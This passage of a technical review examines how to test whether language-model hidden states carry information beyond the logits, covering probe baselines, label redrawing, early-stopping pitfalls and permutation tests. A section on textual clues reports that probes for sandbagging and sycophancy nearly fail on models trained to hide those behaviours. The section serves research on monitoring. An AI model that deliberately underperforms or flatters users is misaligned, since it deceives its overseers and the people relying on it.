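In Harrell's example, adding cholesterol raised the AUC only from 0.770 to 0.795. Chance is 0.5, so cholesterol accounts for 0.025 of the 0.295 above chance, or 8%, which is less than half the fraction of new information.

The two figures differ because AUC and information grow at different rates. Suppose a label is balanced and a predictor's scores follow a bell curve in each class, with equal spread and a large overlap. The score's information about the label is then approximately

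(π/2) × (AUC − 0.5)² nats

An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to about 0.004 nats of information, and an AUC of 0.60 to about 0.016. If the output view gives 0.55 and the hidden state raises this to 0.60, the state accounts for half of the AUC above chance but about three quarters of the information.

An AUC near 1 leaves little room for a gain. Li and colleagues' baseline for Qwen's recall task had an AUC of 0.9889, so adding hidden states could have raised it by at most 0.0111. When they found a better way to read the states, the AUC of the states alone rose from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but the gain over the baseline rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043. Without the log losses, we can't tell whether the state's share is larger on this task or on multiple choice, where the AUC gains were bigger.

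### One decoder for the state, one for the logits

Matched decoders are a form of baselined probing in which the logits are the baseline and log loss is the score:

1. Save the final state and the logits from the same run of the network on every trial.
2. Fit one decoder to the states and another of the same kind to the logits, using the same training trials, and choose each decoder's penalty on a validation set.
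3. On each test trial, subtract the state decoder's log loss from the logit decoder's, and average the differences.

A positive average favours the state. Subtraction is valid for the final state, and with perfect decoders the average equals the numerator of the share. For a state from an earlier layer, conditional probing is better, because subtraction would again penalise the state for information that only the output has.

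Ravulapalli and Chadha used different prompt wordings for training, validation and testing, so neither decoder could succeed by learning one phrasing. They resampled the test trials to get an interval for the average difference.

The comparison's main weakness is that two decoders of the same kind may not fit equally well. The final state of Pythia-1.4B, the model in this test, has 2,048 entries. With 25 possible answers, the state decoder has more than 51,000 weights, while the decoder of the 25 candidate logits has only 625. Both learned from 20 training examples per answer. At an early checkpoint, the logit decoder had the lower loss on the model's errors. Because the state determines the logits, this suggests that the state decoder was poorly fitted. With so few examples, a real advantage of the state could easily go unnoticed. Plotting both losses against the number of training examples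 would show whether either was still falling.

The comparison can also overstate how much the hidden state adds beyond the output. *PR-OPD* (2026) trains probes to tell whether hindsight in a model's context comes from the same attempt at a task or from a different one. Probes on output features, such as the log-probabilities of 64 tokens, were right only 50–52% of the time, while probes on many hidden layers did far better. *PR-OPD* warns that this does not show that the full output lacks the information. The choice of features, their compression or the linear probe may have hidden it.

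### Scoring the probe on the model's errors

A simpler method is to keep only the trials the model gets wrong and count how often a probe recovers the right answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assigned words to keys, with filler text between the assignments, and then asked for one of the words. With 256 tokens of filler, a probe on the last layer recovered the right word in 74% of the trials where Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong one. Chance was about 2%, since there were roughly 50 candidates. The researchers concluded that the answer was "encoded but not used".

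The 74% figure is how often the probe is right when the model is wrong. It is a poor measure of the share of the probe's signal that lies beyond the output, because when only the model's errors are counted, its output has zero accuracy whatever its logits contain.

Suppose a model and a probe are each right on 80% of yes/no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. On the questions the model got wrong, the probe is right 80% of the time and the model is never right. This gap comes entirely from selecting the model's errors, though it looks like hidden knowledge. If we selected the probe's errors instead, the model would be right on 80% of them.

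Selecting the model's errors also reveals part of the answer, since it rules out whatever the model said. With two possible answers, only the correct one remains. With more, the right baseline for the probe is less obvious. Ravulapalli and Chadha's task has 25 possible answers, so blind guessing succeeds 4% of the time. Only six of the answers appear in the prompt, however, so a probe that detects which ones are present can reach 17% without knowing which name goes with which task. If the model has wrongly named one of those six, ruling it out raises this to 20%. Ravulapalli and Chadha use 17% as their main baseline. A probe accuracy of 40% would be ten times the 4% baseline but only twice the 20% one.

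Karim and colleagues also define a quantity close to the share. They divide the chosen candidate's information about the right answer, which they call "used", by the state's information about it, which they call "available". By the chain rule, one minus this ratio equals the share beyond the output, but only when the output view is the top choice. The ratio does not measure the information in the other logits.

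Karim and colleagues' estimates are also hard to combine. They use Fano's inequality, which gives the least information compatible with an error rate, to put the used information at 0.45 nats or more. The same formula gives 2.32 nats for the probe's 74%. Together these figures would put the share beyond the chosen answer at 81%, but the first covers all trials and the second only errors, and Karim and colleagues treat the second as a rough guide, not a formal bound. Even if both were valid lower bounds, their ratio would not be a bound. A share must average over all trials, including those the model gets right, where the state may add little to the answer.

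### Removing the baseline from the state

Residualising leaves the baseline out of the probe and removes its trace from the hidden state instead. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used it to test a probe that predicts whether a model's code will work before the model has written any of it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 attempted 444 programming tasks and solved 40% of them at the first try. The probe read the state at the last token of the prompt. Shorter or longer prompts might go with easier tasks, so the probe could have been measuring little more than length. Di Cicco removed length as follows:

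1. On the training tasks, fit a straight line that predicts each of the state's 2,560 entries from the number of tokens in the prompt.
2. Subtract the line's prediction from that entry in both the training and the test tasks.
3. Train a probe on what remains, and score it on the test tasks.

He repeated all three steps on 50 random splits of the data. The probe's average AUC was 0.881 with the original states and 0.842 after the removal. Prompt length alone gave 0.657.

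The result estimates how well the hidden state predicts success after removing its linear relation to prompt length. It is strong evidence that the probe measures more than length. But prompt length is a property of the input, not the output, and the experiment does not test whether the logits for the first token of the code predict success just as well as the hidden state.

The same steps would work with the margin or a set of logits in place of prompt length. If the view were the full list of logits and the state were the final one, nothing would remain in principle, which matches the share of zero for that view.

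The main weakness of subtracting a fitted straight line is that it removes only a linear relation. In Liang and colleagues' example, the internal signal is the square of the output, and the two are uncorrelated. The fitted line is therefore flat, and subtracting it removes only the signal's average. The remaining signal still predicts the label, even though the output completely determines that signal.

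Di Cicco's own result is fairly safe from this objection. He also trained a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a small neural network on prompt length, and none achieved an AUC above 0.657. If that is close to the highest AUC possible from length, a remaining nonlinear effect of length could not by itself explain an AUC of 0.842.

Length alone has an AUC of 0.657, which is 0.157 above chance, or four times the drop of 0.039. AUCs are not additive, so the drop does not measure how much of the signal comes from length. The difference between 0.842 and 0.657 also does not measure how much the state adds once length is known, because no probe in the comparison was given both.

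### Rebuilding the probe's score

Another approach is to leave the state unchanged and try to reproduce the probe's score from other features. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, did this with probes that predict whether a written solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. The solutions came from seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. The probes used states from the middle of each network and did better than predictors built on features a person can inspect. Balaji wanted to know whether the probes had extra information or just made better use of the same information.

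He collected 119 readable features. They include five statistics of the token probabilities, three measures of length, and nine features of how the written steps relate to one another. The other 102 come from the logit lens and a related tool, the Jacobian lens, both of which translate hidden states into tokens. Most of the features therefore need access to the network's internals, and the set is not an output view. The procedure would be the same with one:

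1. Divide the training problems into groups, and score each group with a probe trained on the others.
2. Fit a penalised linear regression that predicts these scores from the readable features.
3. On new problems, subtract the predicted score from the score of a probe trained on all the training problems.
4. Test whether the remainder still separates correct solutions from incorrect ones.

The probe's mean AUC was 0.75 and the reconstruction's was 0.63. The remainder had a mean AUC of 0.66 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.72 across models. Balaji concluded that a linear combination of the readable features cannot recover the probe's advantage.

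If the regression in the first step uses the probe's scores on the same problems that trained it, the remainder's AUC falls to 0.54, which misleadingly suggests that the probe has almost no signal beyond the output. The probe has between 2,048 and 8,192 inputs, depending on the model, and separates its training examples almost perfectly, so its scores on them are little more than a copy of the correct labels. A regression fitted to those scores therefore predicts correctness itself from the readable features. Subtracting its prediction removes much of the relationship between the probe's score and correctness, whether or not the probe obtained that information from the features.

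Even in its sound form, the test can overstate what the probe adds, because the remainder contains everything the regression failed to reproduce, including information that is in the readable features. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, predicting correctness directly from the readable features gave an AUC of 0.68, better than the probe's 0.65. The reconstruction of the probe's score from those features reached only 0.55, and the remainder still had an AUC of 0.60. Balaji notes that a non-linear reconstruction might also narrow the gap. The test can also understate the state's contribution, because it misses anything in the state that this one probe did not pick up. To turn the test into conditional probing and get a share, one could add the probe's score to the 119 features and compare a predictor's log loss with and without it.

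## When does a better probe not show new information?

A gain in conditional probing may mean only that the output-only probe was badly trained. Liang and colleagues built a test to find out how often this happens, using cases where the internal signal never adds information beyond the output.

### Labels drawn from the output alone

The researchers used vision transformers, which classify images using the same kind of layers as language models. They studied internal routing signals, which control how information moves through the network. Some set how much a layer draws on earlier layers, and others choose which part of a layer handles the input. The researchers reduced these signals to one number per layer, or 8 to 23 numbers per image, and used them to predict whether the network had classified the image correctly.

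For each of six networks, they did the following:

1. Split 10,000 images into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a logistic curve that turns the network's confidence in its top answer into a probability that the answer is correct.
3. On the second half, throw away the real labels and draw new ones at random from that curve. An image with a probability of 0.9 gets the label "correct" nine times in ten.
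4. Train probes to predict the new labels from the output, with and without routing.

The images keep their real outputs and routing signals, so the relationship between the two is unchanged. The new labels depend only on confidence and chance, so the routing signals can't help predict them better than confidence alone does, and any apparent gain from adding those signals is spurious.

The researchers repeated the draw up to 100 times per network and used four output views: the confidence alone, the confidence with four other summary numbers, the sorted class probabilities, and the sorted logits. This gave 1,920 comparisons for each of two probes, a linear one and a small neural network with 64 hidden units. They counted a gain when routing lowered both the log loss and the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) and the 95% interval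 for each reduction was entirely above zero.

The linear probe produced no false gains. The neural probe produced 308 in the 600 comparisons that used confidence alone, and 528 across all 1,920 comparisons. With confidence alone, the count for a single network ranged from 8 to 100 out of 100. Both probes can compute the curve that generated the labels, so the earlier example, in which a linear probe can't compute the square of the output, does not explain these false gains.

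### Stopping at the wrong epoch

A neural probe learns over many passes through its training data, called epochs, and the researcher keeps the weights from one epoch. Liang and colleagues used the early-stopping option in a standard software library, which sets aside a tenth of the training data, measures accuracy on it after every epoch, and keeps the weights with the highest accuracy. They then compared the probes by log loss and Brier score.

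Accuracy does not measure the quality of a probe's probabilities. If an event happens 95% of the time, a probe that gives it a probability of 0.55 makes the same yes/no predictions as one that gives it 0.95, but the first has a log loss of 0.61 nats and the second has 0.20. A probe can therefore reach its best accuracy long before its probabilities are good.

To isolate the effect, the researchers trained every probe for 100 epochs on 120 of the label sets. From each training run, they took two versions of the probe, one chosen by accuracy on held-out data and the other by log loss. The excess loss in the table is the probe's loss minus that of the curve that generated the labels, in nats.

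| | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average epoch, output only | 18 | 56 |
| Average epoch, output and routing | 37 | 42 |
| Excess loss, output only | 0.0264 | 0.0007 |
| Excess loss, output and routing | 0.0144 | 0.0080 |
| Apparent gain from routing | +0.0119 | −0.0073 |
| False gains | 50 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

When accuracy determined when to stop training, the output-only probe stopped far too early, and its poor probabilities made routing look useful. The output-only probe was almost perfect when log loss was used instead, and the probe with routing did worse because it had extra inputs to fit.

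A second version of the neural probe, written separately in another library, gave 83 false gains when the researchers chose the epoch by accuracy and none when they chose it by log loss. When they replaced routing with random noise, there were 80 false gains with accuracy and none with log loss. So choosing the epoch by accuracy made even random numbers seem to contain information beyond the output. Across all 1,920 comparisons, using log loss to decide when to stop training and which epoch to keep reduced the false gains from 528 to zero. The linear probe has no epoch to choose, so it never had this problem.

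### What the repair costs

A method that never reports a gain would also pass this test, so Liang and colleagues planted a real signal. They replaced routing with random numbers and shifted one of them slightly according to the label, which added about 0.005 nats of information beyond the output. For a balanced label, a signal of that size would have an AUC of about 0.56 by itself.

The repaired comparison detected the 0.005-nat signal in 0 of 20 runs in each of two settings. With a signal twice as large, it succeeded in one run of 20 in one setting and none in the other. In the first setting, the average measured gain was −0.0090 nats with no signal, −0.0040 with the 0.005-nat signal, and +0.0009 with twice that signal. The measured gain rose by about as much as the true one, but the comparison rarely detected the signal because fitting the extra inputs had lowered the measured gain to well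 below zero at the start.

Switching back to accuracy does not fix the problem. In the same setting, the faulty comparison showed a gain in 16 of 20 runs with the 0.005-nat signal and in 11 of 20 runs without it.

This cost must be higher for hidden states, so a small amount of extra information in them could easily go unnoticed.

### The conditional permutation test

One way to account for the difficulty of fitting an extra signal is to compare the real routing signals with useless ones that are equally hard to fit, such as the same signals shuffled among the images. But real routing partly repeats the output, which can help a probe that has not learned to use the output properly. Shuffled routing can't help in this way because it no longer matches the output. On the redrawn labels, the neural probe with real routing seemed to beat the one with shuffled routing in 16% of comparisons. Choosing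 the epoch by log loss reduced this to 1.4%.

Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, proposed a shuffle that preserves the relation to the output. When the output has only a few possible values, it is enough to shuffle within groups that share a value (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). For a model that answers YES or NO, we would exchange hidden states only between questions that received the same answer.

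Confidence can take any value, so there are no such groups. Liang and colleagues used probabilities instead:

1. On the first half of the images, estimate how likely each pattern of routing is for a given output. This step uses no correctness labels.
2. On the second half, train a probe on the output alone and another on output and routing, and record the gain.
3. Reassign the routing signals among the images in the second half. The probability of a reassignment is proportional to the product, over all images, of how likely the new routing is for that image's output. To draw one, pair the images at random, and swap the signals of each pair with a probability that depends on how well they fit the two outputs. Repeat this for many rounds.
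4. Train the second probe again on the reassigned routing and record the new gain.
5. Do this for 79 reassignments and compute

p = (1 + number of reassignments with a gain at least as large as the real one) / 80

The researchers counted a result as a detection when p was at most 0.025 for both log loss and Brier score. This meant that at most one of the 79 reassignments could do as well as the real routing on each score.

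All 80 gains share one output-only probe, so if that probe is badly trained, they all rise equally and p doesn't change. The reassigned signals have as many inputs as the real ones, so the error added by fitting extra inputs largely cancels. With log-loss selection, the test found the 0.005-nat signal in 11 of 20 runs in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. When there was no signal, it reported one in 0 of 20 runs and 1 of 20, respectively. A linear probe did much better, detecting the signal in 200 and 191 of 200 runs, but a linear probe can make full use of this kind of planted signal.

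The test is exact only if the estimate in the first step is correct. On the redrawn labels, it gave a false result in 59 of 3,840 evaluations (1.5%), so the estimate seems to have been adequate there. Estimating how thousands of hidden-state entries depend on the output would be far harder. One could instead test a single number, such as the score of a probe trained on other data. If the score contains information beyond the output, the state must contain it too. A negative result would be less conclusive, because the score may omit some of the information in the state.

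### Results on the real labels

Liang and colleagues also applied the test to the networks' real mistakes. They used 22 combinations of routing type, network design and dataset, with at least three training runs of each. Each combination had two probes and four output views, which gave 176 cases in total. The test detected a signal in at least two training runs in 12 of those cases.

All 12 cases use one network design and one type of routing. On average, the real routing did better than the reassigned routing by 0.0012 to 0.0054 nats. In the ordinary comparison, with epochs chosen by accuracy, the gains were up to 0.069 nats.

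Even the 12 cases are uncertain. Four of them no longer met the criterion when the researchers estimated the relation between routing and output in two other ways. In a check on one network, doubling the number of swapping rounds changed one of eight decisions. The real routing also didn't reliably beat random noise in any of the 12, though a real but weak signal could fail that test. The other 164 cases don't show that the output contains everything, because the researchers didn't establish how often the full rule would miss a signal of this size.

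### Clues in the text

A well-fitted comparison can also mislead because of its data, most obviously when the text reveals the behaviour the probe is meant to detect. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes for deliberately performing badly (sandbagging), telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy), and bias. The probes read hidden states from text that often revealed the behaviour, for example in the instructions to the model or in its written reasoning. When the researchers filtered out those tokens, AUC fell by 8 to 38 points on a scale of 100. Such filtering is standard for monitors that read only a model's output, so an unfiltered probe has an unfair advantage over them.

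Filtering may also remove the positions where the hidden states are most informative, so the researchers trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. With these models, the AUC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. The AUC for sandbagging was 0.51, barely above chance, compared with 0.89.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger fall for probes that detect malicious requests, from an AUC of 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. This is strong evidence that the probes relied on those words. But the probes then ranked the requests almost exactly backwards, and an AUC of 0.10 is as far from chance as 0.90, so the result does not show that the hidden states contained no information about intent.

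Probes don't always depend on such clues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict what capabilities a request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were 12 to 23 percentage points more accurate than a classifier that only counted words. To tell whether a probe depends on such clues, researchers need to compare it with a baseline that gets the same text.

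### Labels that depend on the form of the answer

In an earlier experiment, Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, and probes on the models' hidden states seemed to predict which ones were correct. They then built a baseline from ten features of the visible answer, including its length, format and completeness. Because of what they found, they restricted their main experiment to YES and NO.

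They first labelled an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the true conclusion. On new data, the ten features had an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. They then had two advanced language models judge the answers. With these labels, for a model with 4 billion parameters, the ten features had an AUC of 0.947 under a strict standard and 0.970 under a lenient one, while the probe had 0.818 and 0.837. Combining the probe with the features did no better than the features alone. The tested models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which anyone could see from the answer.

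The keyword labels had also created a false signal. The number of matching keywords depends partly on an answer's length and completeness, and hidden states reflect these too. A probe can therefore predict the label without any information about whether the conclusion is right. Testing on new problems does not expose the error, because the same rule labels those answers as well. The judges' strict standard counted 5.5% of answers as correct, compared with 15.7% under the keyword rule, so most of the answers the rule accepted were wrong by that standard.

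Other labelling rules have similar faults. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that a 224-token limit caused many school mathematics answers to be marked wrong because the model had not finished writing. Under that limit, 60.6% of answers were marked correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the software could read were correct. A probe trained on the 224-token labels would partly predict how long the model's answer would be. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the stored labels mark some answers of "true" as wrong where the reference answer is "yes". Its probes also did worse than a simple length-based rule in all 20 runs.

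The hidden states of a model writing free text may still contain information about correctness, but an experiment can't demonstrate this when the visible answer already explains the labels.

### Choosing the best layer

Choosing the layer by its test score can inflate a probe's result. Suppose a network has 28 layers, a probe on any of them has a true AUC of 0.80, and the test set has 100 questions of each class. Each measured AUC then has a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 0.06 too high on average. Neighbouring layers contain similar information, so the real bias is smaller. It always favours the probe, though, because scoring the output involves no choice of layer.

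Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured this bias in networks that process recordings of brain activity. Across 36 combinations of network, dataset and starting weights, choosing the layer on test data raised the score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine combinations, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the last layer when chosen on test data, but the layer chosen on separate validation data did worse than the last layer. In one network, a lead of 0.006 over the last layer became a deficit of 0.139. In 11 combinations, an intermediate layer really was better than the last layer.

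The bias can also be negligible. Villuri and colleagues used 1,200 questions in their YES/NO experiment, and for the smallest model the same layer scored best in all 30 rounds of testing. Choosing the layer properly changed the AUC by at most 0.001. One of Jeon and colleagues' datasets has only 159 test samples, from four people, so chance can have a much larger effect.

Choosing a probe's layer without using the test data takes little extra work. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) picks the layer by cross-validation within the training data, using the same score as the final evaluation. With a small dataset, nested cross-validation makes this choice separately for each test portion. But as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out, nesting can't correct wrong labels or a split that puts closely related examples in both training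 and test data.

### Easy and hard questions

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may only be detecting which questions are hard. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten get a score of 1. One answer to the second is correct, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUC over all 20 answers is 0.9, even though right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score.

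Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two abilities:

AUC over all answers = λ × AUC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUC between questions

Here λ is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which both answer the same question. The example has 100 pairs. The 18 pairs within a question all have tied scores, which gives an AUC of 0.5. The score orders 81 of the other 82 correctly, so the total AUC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 81/82 = 0.9. If a dataset has only one answer per question, λ is zero, and even a perfect AUC doesn't show whether the probe can judge a particular attempt.

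Problem difficulty can account for most of a typical probe score. Bulut took 192,000 solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1 and predicted whether each succeeded from the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. This gave an AUC of 0.873 without using the solution itself. He also rebuilt a published type of probe that reads hidden states near the start of a solution. After four tokens, its AUC was 0.849 across all solutions but 0.496 among solutions to the same problem.

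Difficulty is real information about correctness, and a monitor is free to use it. But much of it is visible in the question, so a probe's success does not show that we need the hidden states. Kirin's probe read the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning on logic questions, before the model had stated an answer. Hidden states raised the AUC by 0.153 over a baseline of token probabilities. When the baseline also had six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, the gain was 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. (Kirin also changed how the probe combined its inputs, which may explain part of the fall.)

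Kirin's probe detected more than question difficulty. In 73 pairs, each containing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, it scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time. But a simple classifier that used only the words in the same 48 tokens did so 75% of the time, so the probe's signal was also in the text.

How much hidden states add to a good baseline depends on the property being predicted. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, adding hidden states to features of the prompt improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points or less, which is within the noise. The gain was 7.4 points for predicting whether a model would refuse to answer or make something up. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares probes with the model's own judgement of its answers to mathematics problems. The probes did better at all five difficulty levels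 for all three models, by 0.021 to 0.188 in AUC. Easy problems alone can't explain that advantage, although problems within one level still differ in difficulty.

### Checks for a sound comparison

A result that passes one of these checks still needs the others. Kirin's probe passed the within-question test but did no better than a reader of the text, and the keyword labels of Villuri and colleagues passed a test on new problems. Redrawing labels is also easy to do with language models. For a yes/no task, we can fit a curve from the margin to the probability that YES is correct, draw new labels from it, and run the whole analysis again. Any gain from the hidden state then comes from an error in the analysis.

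| Check | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Choose epochs and penalties by the score used in the comparison | A badly trained output baseline makes the hidden state look useful |
| Repeat the analysis with labels drawn from the output alone | A flaw in the procedure passes for information beyond the output |
| Plant a signal of known size | A method too weak to find a signal passes for proof that there is none |
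| Compare with signals reassigned according to the output | The cost of fitting extra inputs hides a small signal, or a signal that repeats the output looks new |
| Give the baseline all the text that the probe's hidden states cover | The probe gets credit for words that anyone can read |
| Check the labels against independent judgements | The probe predicts an answer's length or format instead of its correctness |
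| Choose the layer without the test data | A lucky layer beats the output |
| Compare answers to the same question, or add question features to the baseline | The probe recognises hard questions and seems to recognise mistakes |

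## When a model answers wrongly, is the right answer already in its logits?

Much of the evidence that language models know answers they fail to give comes from questions about facts. A single reply is a poor test of knowledge, because a model may get a question right in one phrasing and wrong in another. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore scored many possible answers to each question. They paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and defined

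K = fraction of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score

K is the AUC of a given score within one question, except that a tie counts as a failure. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal computations gives a higher average K than every score based only on its token probabilities.

### Ranking a thousand answers

Gekhman and colleagues put about 1,700 questions to each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The answer to each question was a person's spouse, a book's author, the company that makes a product, or a musician's record label. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if the model had not produced it, and had another language model judge every answer.

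They tested three scores from the output. The first is the probability of generating the answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The second adjusts that probability for the answer's length. The third, P(True), comes from giving the model the question with a proposed answer and asking it to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. The score is the probability of "A" relative to "B". The internal score came from a linear probe on a hidden state that reflects both question and answer. The probe's training set had 2,000 other questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

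The table gives scores from Gemma-2-9B for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
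| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its relative lead over the best output score was 14% for Llama-3-8B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 57% for Gemma-2-9B, an average of 40%. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, the relative lead was 12.5%. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

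The probe did not simply learn the facts from its own training questions. On balanced test pairs for Qwen3-32B, it was right 64% of the time, while classifiers given only the words of the question and answer were right about 50% of the time.

The practical benefit was smaller than one would expect from the gap in K. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.3% when choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples and 23.7% when choosing the sample with the highest probe score.

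The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but the experiment tested only three, and none of them was trained. Gekhman and colleagues call their result a lower bound because a better internal score might exist. A better output score might exist too, and it would shrink the gap. In the Volvo example, P(True) fails to rank a pair correctly only because "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tie at 0.980. Probabilities close to 1 easily round to the same value, and the difference between the logits of "A" and "B" might have separated the two answers.

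### Choosing among thirty samples

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. They had trained the probe to detect errors from the hidden state at the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about Connecticut's capital. The questions covered trivia, arithmetic and ambiguous pronouns. The probe's choices were more accurate overall than greedy decoding, a random sample or a majority vote.

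The gains reached 30 to 40 points on some kinds of question, including those on which Mistral-7B-Instruct gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the right answer at least once. A majority vote fails on such questions almost by definition, so a large lead over it is unsurprising. The probe still had to find the right answer among the samples, which shows that the hidden states help to identify it. But all three baselines use only emitted text, so the experiment does not show whether the token probabilities of the 30 answers would have identified the right one as well.

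Orgad and colleagues did use logits as a baseline for detecting errors in greedy answers. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, the probe had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score from the logits. Probes rarely did better than the logits on tasks other than the one they were trained on. The researchers concluded that earlier reports of a general internal signal for truth may have been overstated.

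### A verdict behind a misplaced threshold

A yes/no question makes the comparison with the output much simpler. In the logic test by Villuri and colleagues, each of the 600 invalid conclusions differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually one that reversed the meaning, such as adding "not". Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, although the AUC was 0.887 for its margin and 0.964 for the probe.

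The margins ranked the conclusions well but were all above zero, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above it. To correct the answers, the researchers replaced zero with a fitted threshold and tested it on held-out structures, as they had the probe. The threshold was about 2.93 in every round and raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so moving the threshold closed 31 points of the 40-point gap between the model's accuracy and the probe's.

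Worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. Four examples lowered the mean margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the margin's AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, accuracy was lower the further the mean margin was from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Instruction training did not create the offset. The base version of the 0.6B model, which had no instruction training, already had a mean margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero.

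The larger models had well-placed thresholds. The last row of the table is a rough estimate calculated from the two AUCs.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, only YES or NO allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
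| Share beyond the margin (estimate) | 40% | 9% | 8% |

The estimate again assumes bell-curve scores with equal spread in each class. It gives 0.27 nats for the margin and 0.45 for the probe in the smallest model, and 0.51 and 0.56 in the largest. It also assumes that the probe contains all the information in the margin, so combining the two could give a larger share. For the 4B and 8B models, the 95% intervals for the probe's lead begin barely above zero, so the true share could also be close to zero.

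Villuri and colleagues describe the signal beyond the margin as real but thin. That fits the larger models, but for the smallest, a lead of only 0.076 in AUC corresponds to a substantial share of the information. Even there, moving the threshold accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy.

The 4B model answered 82 of the 1,200 questions wrongly. A probe trained on other structures was right on 52 of those 82 (63.4%). Across all 1,200 questions, which is the fairer comparison, the probe was right 95.0% of the time and the model 93.2%. The probe must therefore have been wrong on about 30 questions that the model answered correctly, so its net gain was about 22 questions.

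### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, the margin and the probe together help to show why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Case | Margin | Probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | Move the threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Read the hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | None that only reads the model differently |

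The smallest model's logic answers mainly show miscalibration, with some concealment. "Concealed" means only that the margin lacks the information, and other logits may contain it. "Absent" means that a linear probe doesn't find the information, though it may still be encoded in a more complicated way. More computation may also help where a better method of reading out the model's answer can't. When the 0.6B model could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering the logic questions, its accuracy rose to 90.2%.

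Some failures fit none of the three cases. When the researchers asked the 4B model for arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one arrangement, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. Moving the threshold can't fix this, but reversing the margin's sign can, so the information is still in the two logits.

All these scores are also harder to interpret because an invalid conclusion in the logic test may simply sound implausible. Without the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. The premises mattered much more when the invalid conclusion used the same words in different roles. In that case, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

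To remove this clue altogether, Villuri and colleagues built a maze task. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up. The model must say whether a stated final position is right. Every wrong position is the correct endpoint of another path, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether the answer is right. A probe given only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

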